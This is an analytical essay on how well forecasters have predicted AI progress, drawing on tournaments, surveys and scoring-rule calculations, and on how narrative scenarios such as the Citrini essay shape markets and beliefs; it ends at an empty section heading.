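A precise definition makes a forecast easier to check, but it can also make the forecast less useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but pointed out that the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too narrow to matter much for policy.

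### Where forecasters expected too little

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a rare case in which people forecast both AI's near future and humanity's distant future. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and others experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) used to score them. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

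| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. The same general improvement in language models probably explains all four. If they therefore count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of only about two to four, rather than the factor of about 65 we would get by treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios.

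Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes a disagreement among forecasting researchers about the underestimates since 2022. Some see them as one large correlated error, of a kind that even good forecasters sometimes make, and expect future errors to be more balanced. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, which normally starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little for the present case, fails for AI. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady returns from building larger models, may have done better in this field.

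The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Superforecasters predicted less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

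Individual participants also did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, a forecaster who cannot beat them has not shown that her judgement adds anything. The medians of many participants' forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but they did not beat the trend rule.

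In a LEAP survey in November and December 2025, experts forecast the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026).

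The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks rests on a test of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader of the post noted. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. With so few problems, the usual 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.2's success rate on similar ones runs from about 15 to 58 per cent. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, but the test gives only a rough measure of the error.

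The next miss involved a better-known measure, METR's 80 per cent time horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added the preview of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

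Anyone could have checked the experts' collective forecast against the trend and seen that it implied a slowdown. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year, the time horizon would have to double 1.18 times, or once every 216 days. That is slower than any of METR's three estimates for its 50 per cent time horizon. At the middle estimate of 131 days, the time horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Some of the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

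### A group that got benchmarks about right

People who already expected fast progress made better forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of it through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual results.

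| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
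| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to about 25 per cent. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 per cent too low, and those who answered after it were about 10 per cent too high. The overall median combined the two groups, so it almost exactly matched the result.

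The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been closer than the table suggests, because faulty problems may have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If models reliably failed those problems, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent.

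The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an outdated number for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple within a year, but it grew 4.8 times, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70 to 87 per cent of the ranges for test scores contained it, but only 58 per cent of those for revenue did. These respondents had a roughly accurate sense of their uncertainty about test scores, but were overconfident about revenue.

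Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she too had been somewhat optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. The common belief is the opposite, that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness.

### Where forecasts ran ahead

Predictions about jobs have a worse record of being premature. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016. AI had become useful for reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly.

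Forecasters in the 2025 survey also overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology. Some who gave the highest figures expected AI to affect the job market enough to alarm the public within a year. The share of Americans concerned about technology rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent.

These cases don't show that forecasts of job losses will always be wrong. Few such forecasts give both an exact number and a date that has already passed. In February 2026, Thompson described a prediction that AI would automate all white-collar tasks within twelve months, and that period has not yet ended. LEAP has asked its experts a question that can be scored. The median expert expects new hires with up to a year's experience to stay near 7 per cent of hiring at 15 large technology companies, compared with 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023.

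Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast. Todd suggests correcting for this by assuming that whatever a leader promises within six months will take between six and 18, a rule that would have worked well over the past 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* was also somewhat too fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by members of the team behind the scenario, estimates that events have moved at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

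Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Metaculus has a long-running question about the first general AI system, which would have to pass a demanding conversation test, assemble a model car and do well on exams and programming problems. In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), Todd reports that the median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020 but had moved up to 2031 by December 2024. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a forecast of October 2032.

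The earlier shift, of almost four decades in about four years, suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly at first. If they could have foreseen that further news would keep bringing the date closer, they should have moved it at once. The later shift is harder to interpret, because a forecaster's median date can move later even when her view of AI stays the same. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, which puts her median about six and a half years away. If a year passes without AGI and she keeps the same belief, the median is still six and a half years away, so the date moves a year later. The Metaculus median moved by one to two years in 19 months, about as much as hers would.

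### Whether short-run success carries over

The tournament could test whether people with good records on short-run AI questions also know more about the long run, because the same people answered short-run questions and estimated the risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between their short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

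This does not prove there is no link, because the study could have missed a weak one. Even with all 169 participants included, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A person's score on 38 questions is also an imprecise measure of skill, which makes any real link look weaker. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

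In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 also had nearly the same accuracy on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Benchmark forecasts might not settle this dispute, because people can disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree more about what the scores mean than about how fast they will rise.

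Forecasters do show skill over somewhat longer periods on ordinary questions. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But 300 days ahead is far short of 2100, and these questions were mostly about politics and world affairs.

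The record of AI forecasters is another reason not to assume that skill at forecasting one subject carries over to another. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus contest on a wide range of events. But Astral Codex Ten reports that earlier in the summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September.

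Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that if we should trust any estimates of AI risk, we should trust those of forecasting experts rather than AI experts. The tournament's results have since weakened that view. The two groups were equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI questions.

### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who assess events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95 per cent chance of showing the better record?

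The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. She scores 0 if she gave it 100 per cent, −0.69 if she gave it 50 per cent, and −4.6 if she gave it 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under this score. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), they would each need about a trillion.

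These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck, because one of them may get more questions with predictable answers. This luck has to average out before such a small difference in skill can be detected. The hundred million is also only a rough estimate, calculated as 1 divided by 0.01 to the fourth power. A fuller calculation on the same assumption gives about two billion.

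If F and G answer the same questions, they share the luck. They get identical scores whenever the true probability is at least 1 per cent, so only the remaining questions matter. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01, and let p be a true probability below it. There are two possible results:

- If the event does not happen, F scores higher than G by about ε − p.
- If it does happen, F scores lower than G by ln(ε/p).

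F usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. Averaged over all questions, including those on which the two agree, F's expected lead per question is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the lead is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead after N questions, the expected lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 108,000

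This calculation assumes that F's total lead follows a bell curve. That is only roughly right, because an event with a chance below 1 per cent would happen in only about five of the 108,000 questions. Using a Poisson distribution to count these rare events gives about 140,000 questions. For the Brier score, the bell-curve method gives about 80,000. Asking both forecasters the same questions therefore cuts the number needed from a hundred million or more to roughly a hundred thousand.

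That is still far more resolved questions than any forecaster has on record. The tournament had 38. So we can learn almost nothing from a forecaster's general record on elections, prices and test scores about whether their 1 per cent should have been one in a million.

But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events. Only about 1,400 of the 140,000 questions have true probabilities below 1 per cent, and the rest contribute nothing to the comparison, so researchers who asked only about rare events would need about 1,400 questions. A simpler check needs even fewer. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so they were probably too high. The same check on forecasts of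 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events.

Short records can also hide the opposite error. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the logarithmic score carries a severe penalty for underestimates, which is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens. But the penalty applies only if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million to each of 38 independent events that each have a true chance of 1 per cent. There is a 68 per cent chance that none occurs, in which case she will score better than someone who correctly gave each event 1 per cent.

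Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes still holds. Three hundred forecasts of bank failures, earthquakes and coups could show that someone overestimates the chance of rare events in general, but not that she overestimates the chance of AI causing human extinction. They compare this to a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections, however long, gives us no reason to believe her about aliens.

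### A checklist for judging a forecaster's record

- Read the exact question and how it was to be settled. "AGI" may mean passing exams or replacing every worker.
- Check the date of each forecast and what had already happened by then. A forecast from the week after a new model comes out is easier than one from the week before.
- Count the resolved forecasts, then ask how many separate surprises they contain. Four benchmarks that rose together may count as one.
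- Compare the forecasts with "no change" and with the existing trend.
- Look for errors that lean one way, separately for test scores, revenue and jobs.
- If the forecaster gives ranges, check how often they contained the answer. About eight in ten of her 80 per cent ranges should have done so.
- Compare two forecasters only on questions that both answered, at about the same time.
- For a claim about a rare event, look for a record on rare events. Testing a probability p takes about 3/p independent cases, or 300 for a probability of 1 per cent.
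- For a claim about the distant future, ask which of its assumptions the short-run record has tested. Someone who predicted every benchmark correctly may still be wrong about what happens when AI systems can do most jobs.

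## Why stories fill the gap where evidence is missing

Forecasters have a track record of predicting AI's test scores, but almost none of predicting its effects on a whole economy. People still have to decide what a software company is worth or whether to change careers, and many rely on a story about how events will unfold. The essay that prompted Thompson's article was one such story. Journalists, traders and economists argued over whether it was plausible and how much of the next day's fall in American share prices it had caused.

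### The Citrini essay

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with Alap Shah, a technology investor who contributed the idea. Most of the essay is an invented memo, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, dated 30 June 2028. In the preface, the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it wanted to model a possibility that few people had explored. By the memo's date, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

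The story begins with AI agents that write software. Business customers realise they could build some of the programs they rent, so they demand discounts. They also lay off office staff, which hurts software companies that charge per user, because a customer that cuts 15 per cent of its workforce cancels 15 per cent of its licences. The software companies then lay off their own staff and spend part of the savings on AI. In the essay's example, a company's annual spending on employees falls from $100 million to $70 million, while its spending on AI rises from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million even though its AI budget has quadrupled, so AI suppliers keep growing while the rest of the economy weakens.

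In Citrini's scenario, dismissed workers spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Well-paid people account for a large share of consumer spending, and Citrini supposes that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and replace more staff with AI, which reduces spending again. Software companies then default on loans from private lenders, and life insurers that hold such loans get into trouble. Share prices crash in November 2027, and by mid-2028 people are asking whether even borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages.

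Citrini describes a loop with "no natural brake", but whether it stops depends on how many white-collar jobs employers cut when spending falls, and the essay gives no figure for this. Suppose a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3.5 per cent, the middle of Citrini's range. Suppose also, as an illustration, that employers cut 0.3 per cent of white-collar jobs for every 1 per cent fall in spending. The second round of job losses is then 1.05 per cent, about half the first, and all the rounds together come to about 4.2 per cent. If employers cut 0.6 per cent instead, which is roughly what Citrini's story requires, the second round is 2.1 per cent, slightly larger than the first, and the losses keep growing.

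### What moved share prices

On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent, IBM by 13 per cent and DoorDash, a food delivery company, by 6.6 per cent. Citrini had called DoorDash the "poster child" for businesses that depend on customers' habits, because an AI agent would compare every delivery service and pick the cheapest. That afternoon the market commentator DePorre (2026) named the essay as the primary reason for the selling. Shah said he had expected only a small reaction, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*

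IBM's fall, the most dramatic of the three, probably had more to do with other news. Citrini does not mention IBM, and Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) links the fall to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Code tool could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that banks, insurers and governments widely run on IBM machines. The essay also does not mention the security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler, whose shares fell sharply too. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that cybersecurity shares were falling for the second trading day in a row after Anthropic released a security tool. The first of those days came before the essay.

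Trade policy was another possible cause. Over the weekend President Trump had said he would raise his global tariff to 15 per cent, and Newswav's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* attributes Monday's worldwide fall in share prices to the resulting uncertainty. Brady (2026) notes that European markets fell on Tuesday as a tariff of 10 per cent took effect.

For some time before the essay appeared, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might harm. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) describes a 1.6 per cent fall in the S&P 500 on 12 February, ten days before the essay, as investors looked for companies likely to lose out to AI. A fund of software shares lost 4.8 per cent on the Monday after the essay, which brought its decline since September to roughly 35 per cent. If the fund stood at 100 in September, it was at about 68 before that Monday and 65 after it, so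 around nine-tenths of the decline came before Citrini's story was published. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that the week's dip may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

A later study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), examines share prices on the same days. It uses abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected from its past behaviour. Around an event dated 24 February, the sharpest falls were among companies whose revenue would suffer most if AI made it faster to modernise old software. That pattern fits the COBOL announcement at least as well as it fits the essay. The study cannot separate the effects of the essay, the announcement and the tariffs, because its three-day window, 23 to 25 February, includes all three. It describes its results as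 exploratory.

The essay more plausibly caused DoorDash's fall, since Citrini discussed the company at length. But even if it caused the whole fall, investors need not have believed the story. Suppose DoorDash would lose 80 per cent of its value in Citrini's scenario, and investors had never considered that possibility. A fall of 6.6 per cent would then mean that they now gave the scenario a chance of about 8 per cent (0.066 divided by 0.8). By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent fall in the S&P 500 would mean that they gave the essay's 38 per cent crash a chance of less than 3 per cent. Thompson writes that investors treated the essay like news from the future, but investors who thought the scenario unlikely, and had not considered it before, could have produced the same prices. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to sell.

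### Citadel Securities' reply

Within days Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises. Flight mocked the idea that anyone could infer job destruction from a hypothetical story when economists can hardly predict employment two months ahead. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and that the share of people using generative AI daily at work was "unexpectedly stable".

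These figures are good evidence that no collapse was under way in early 2026. They are weaker evidence against the scenario, in which job advertisements fall sharply at the end of 2026 and the recession comes in 2027.

Flight's economic arguments apply to later years too. He argues that even if a technology can improve itself, the economy won't necessarily adopt it as fast as it improves. Replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take far more computing power than companies use today, and the extra demand would raise the price of computing. Employers would stop replacing people at any task where computing costs more than a worker. Citrini instead assumes that AI labor will be cheap, with an agent doing a $180,000 job for $200 a month.

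Flight also argues that the money companies save does not disappear. They can lower prices, which lets customers buy more, or keep higher profits, which owners then spend, invest or pay in tax. For example, suppose automation moves $100 from wages to profits, and that workers would have spent $90 of it while owners spend $40. Consumer demand falls by $50, but if companies also invest an extra $50 in data centres, total demand stays the same. The companies in Citrini's scenario put their record profits back into AI, and this spending is income for someone. Flight concludes that the scenario requires wages to collapse while owners leave their gains unspent.

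Workers could still do badly even if Flight is right about total demand. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this possibility with the Financial Times, citing the "Engels' pause". The economist Robert Allen gave this name to a period in early industrial Britain when output per person rose but wages stagnated. In the example above, the $50 invested in data centres keeps demand up without returning anything to the people who lost the $100.

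Flight ends with Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour working week, which was wrong because people found new things to want as they grew richer. Citrini had anticipated this argument and countered that new industries created jobs in the past because only people could do the new work, whereas AI might be able to do it too. Neither side has data that would show whether the historical pattern will hold for AI, so both rely on stories, Flight on one in which the pattern continues and Citrini on one in which it breaks.

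### Why people act on stories

Thompson thinks stories fill in because timely information about AI's economic effects is scarce. This explains why there is room for stories, but not why people risk money on them or why one story spreads further than another.

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert argues that when people cannot calculate how an investment will turn out, they imagine a future and act as if it will come true. He calls these imagined futures "fictional expectations" because they describe things that do not exist yet, so nobody can compare them with the facts. He doesn't mean that they are false.

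Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and earns $250 million a year (invented figures). The operator recovers the cost if the processors remain useful for four years, but loses $250 million if they last only three. It cannot work out from past records which to expect. But if the operator, its bank and its customers all imagine strong demand for AI, they can agree on a loan and a contract. Beckert's theory explains how they can act together, but it does not establish whether they are right about demand.

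To explain why some stories spread, the American economist Robert Shiller compares them to diseases. In *Narrative Economics* (2019) he uses a standard model of epidemics, in which people catch a story from others, pass it on for a while and then lose interest. Let R be the number of people to whom an average teller passes the story at the start, when hardly anyone has heard it. If R is below 1, the story dies out. If R is above 1, the share of people who eventually hear it, z, satisfies this equation:

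z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

With R at 1.1, about 18 per cent of people eventually hear the story, and with R at 1.5, about 58 per cent do. A slightly more vivid version can therefore reach three times as many people. Accuracy is not a term in the equation, so it affects the spread only if it makes people more willing to repeat the story or slower to drop it. A fictional memo with company names and exact dates may spread further than a cautious forecast for reasons unrelated to the evidence for either.

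Shiller traces the fear that machines will take people's jobs back to the nineteenth century. He suggests that this fear made the Great Depression worse because worried people put off spending. A story like Citrini's could harm the economy in the same way even if AI never replaced many workers. Much of Shiller's evidence is counts of how often certain words appeared in newspapers and books, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. People may talk more about losing jobs to machines because they are already losing jobs. Likewise, the Citrini essay may have spread because investors were already nervous, rather than making them nervous.

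In *Conviction Narrative Theory* (2022), Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett propose that people facing radical uncertainty, without usable probabilities, adopt the story that seems to explain the facts best and feels right. They use it to imagine what will happen, and how they feel about that future leads them to approach or avoid it. Other people influence every step, since most stories come from someone else. For example, an investor might explain a fall in software shares with the story that AI is replacing software companies, picture further losses, feel alarmed and sell.

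In experiments reported in Johnson and Tuckett's *Narrative Expectations in Financial Forecasting* (2022), people read news about a company, saw a later share price, and predicted where the price would go next. In standard financial theory, the later price already reflects the news, so the news should not help. Participants nevertheless expected prices to keep rising after good news and to keep falling after bad news. The effect was stronger when the news was a prediction about the company's future than when it was a report of past results, although both were equally old. In further experiments, these expectations affected how people divided their money between investments, partly through their feelings about the news. Professional analysts responded much as amateurs did.

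Real share prices sometimes keep drifting in the direction of past news, so some participants may have relied on knowledge of markets instead of a story. But that knowledge would not easily explain why predictions had more effect than results did.

Johnson, Merchant and Keil tested another part of the theory in *Belief Digitization* (2020). In eight studies they gave people two possible explanations, one more plausible than the other. Participants accepted that the less plausible one might be true, but ignored it when they made predictions. For an investor who reasons this way, a small change in belief can cause a large change in her forecast. Suppose she thinks a software company has a 90 per cent chance of large losses if AI spreads fast and a 10 per cent chance if it spreads slowly. When the probability she gives the fast story rises from 45 to 55 per cent, her estimate of the chance of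 large losses should rise from 46 to 54 per cent. If she considers only the more likely story, it jumps from 10 to 90 per cent.

These experiments show that people reason from stories even when better methods are available. They are weaker evidence about radical uncertainty, because an experimenter must know the correct answer to show that participants got it wrong. When nobody knows it, as with AI's effects in 2028, the experiments cannot show whether choosing by story leads to worse decisions than the alternatives.

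### Deep hype

If shared pictures of the future attract money, people who need money have a reason to supply them. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) extends Beckert's idea to criticise the AI industry. Ordinary hype is short-lived because a product eventually arrives or disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check it now and investment can continue for years.

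Companies disagree about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, it could arrive at any time from March 2030 to June 2038. Nobody could yet have shown that he was wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in what was then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings of catastrophe also help to raise money, because they make the technology seem important and present its developers as the people who can keep it safe.

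The funding round fits this argument but does not establish it. Investors may have paid because the promise was impossible to check, or despite that, because of things they could check, such as OpenAI's fast-growing sales. Separating these explanations would require comparing companies that had similar sales and products but differed in whether their promises were vague or specific and dated. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by AI leaders and makes no such comparison.

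Distant promises can also be checked eventually. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, estimated a 50 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2028. People will soon know whether it has arrived by then, if they can agree on what counts as AGI, but a single outcome cannot refute a 50 per cent forecast.

Belsunces Gonçalves's argument that AGI is a fiction also depends partly on the disputed claim that AGI is not technically feasible. The paper cites researchers who believe this, but also others who think language models already amount to AGI. Evidence that investors profit from a belief does not show which group is right.

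A storyteller's interests should still affect how much the telling counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being true. An investor who profits from the claim would repeat it whether or not it was true, so hearing it from her gives the reader no reason to go above or below 10 per cent. A researcher with nothing to gain would make the claim 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from him triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the chance to 25 per cent.

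The same caution applies to pessimists. Van Geelen sells investment research, and a famous essay is good for that business. In another article, Fortune (2026) reports his claim that his own portfolio has gained more than 200 per cent since May 2023. Shah manages money and has named the companies he expects to win and lose from AI.

Stories of slow change also serve interests. Software companies want shareholders to believe that customers will keep renewing their licences, and their lenders want the loans to look safe. AI developers that oppose regulation benefit if lawmakers think the dangers are decades away. A reader who discounted only the dramatic stories would end up trusting people who have a stake in the calm ones.

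### What imagined futures are good for

People have to imagine something new before they can prepare for it. Statistics describe what has already happened, so a government that waited for statistics on mass unemployment from AI would start planning only after people had lost their jobs. Citrini's stated purpose is preparation, and the day after publication Shah suggested that governments consider taxing windfall gains from AI to soften the effect of job losses.

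A story can also raise questions that people can answer now, even if the story is unlikely. Before reading the essay, an insurance regulator might not have asked how much of life insurers' money is in loans to software companies. Suppose she finds an insurer with 30 per cent of its assets in private loans, a quarter of them to software companies, and capital equal to 8 per cent of its assets (all invented figures). In the essay, one large software loan falls to 58 cents on the dollar. If all the insurer's software loans fell that far, it would lose 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.42, or about 3.2 per cent of its assets, which is almost 40 per cent of its capital. The regulator can collect the real figures and decide whether they worry her without estimating how likely Citrini's scenario is.

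Economists can turn a story into a model to find out what its outcome depends on. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) does this for a chain of events much like Citrini's, from lost jobs through weak spending to trouble in credit markets. In its simulations, rapid adoption of AI can reduce demand enough to cause a crisis. The depth of the crisis depends on how quickly new kinds of work appear for people and how the government responds. A large and fast enough redistribution of income prevents the fall in demand altogether. The model is compatible with Citrini's story, in which the government responds too slowly, but in the model the crisis is partly a political choice.

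The study also lists observations that would count heavily against its scenario if all of them held by 2028:

- Wages in occupations exposed to AI grow at least as fast as the average.
- New jobs that use AI appear at least as fast as new jobs did in earlier periods of automation.
- AI lowers prices by more than it holds down pay, so the typical household can buy more.
- Defaults and borrowing costs do not rise in the parts of the credit and mortgage markets most exposed to AI.

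## Testing a scenario before relying on it

Few scenarios come with a list of observations that would count against them, so readers usually have to work out their own. Anyone who wants to rely on a scenario, whether to choose a career or to draft a law, can test it in five steps:

1. Mark each claim as measured, extrapolated or invented. Anyone can look up a measured claim. An extrapolated claim extends a measured series beyond its last point, and an invented claim has no series behind it.
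2. Find the assumption on which the ending depends. It is often the one about which informed people disagree most.
3. Estimate the chain. Give each step a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) on the supposition that all the earlier steps have happened, then multiply the credences.
4. Write the strongest rival story, which starts from the same measured facts but ends differently.
5. Name something that people would see by a given date if the story were right, and probably would not see if the rival story were.

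### Why detail misleads

Each added detail makes a story less probable, because more has to come true. The chance that AI takes over AI research and China steals the leading model cannot be higher than the chance that AI takes over AI research. Yet readers often find the longer story more believable.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent of the students chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

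Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. That reading cannot explain another experiment, in which each person saw only one description. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

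The lower figure may have been the worse estimate. Perhaps the first group could not think of anything that would cause a break, and the invasion of Poland gave the second group a cause. A detailed scenario can therefore make people overestimate the probability of the whole sequence of events, while also showing them that its outcome is more likely than they had thought.

Merely imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that imagining an outcome can affect behaviour too.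 They told some householders about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits at home. Later, about 20 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second subscribed.

Counting cases helps in judging how likely a scenario is. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students mistakenly gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made this mistake. A reader can test a scenario in the same way by picturing 100 ways the next few years could go and estimating how many include the first step, then how many of those also include the second.

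### Long chains and many routes

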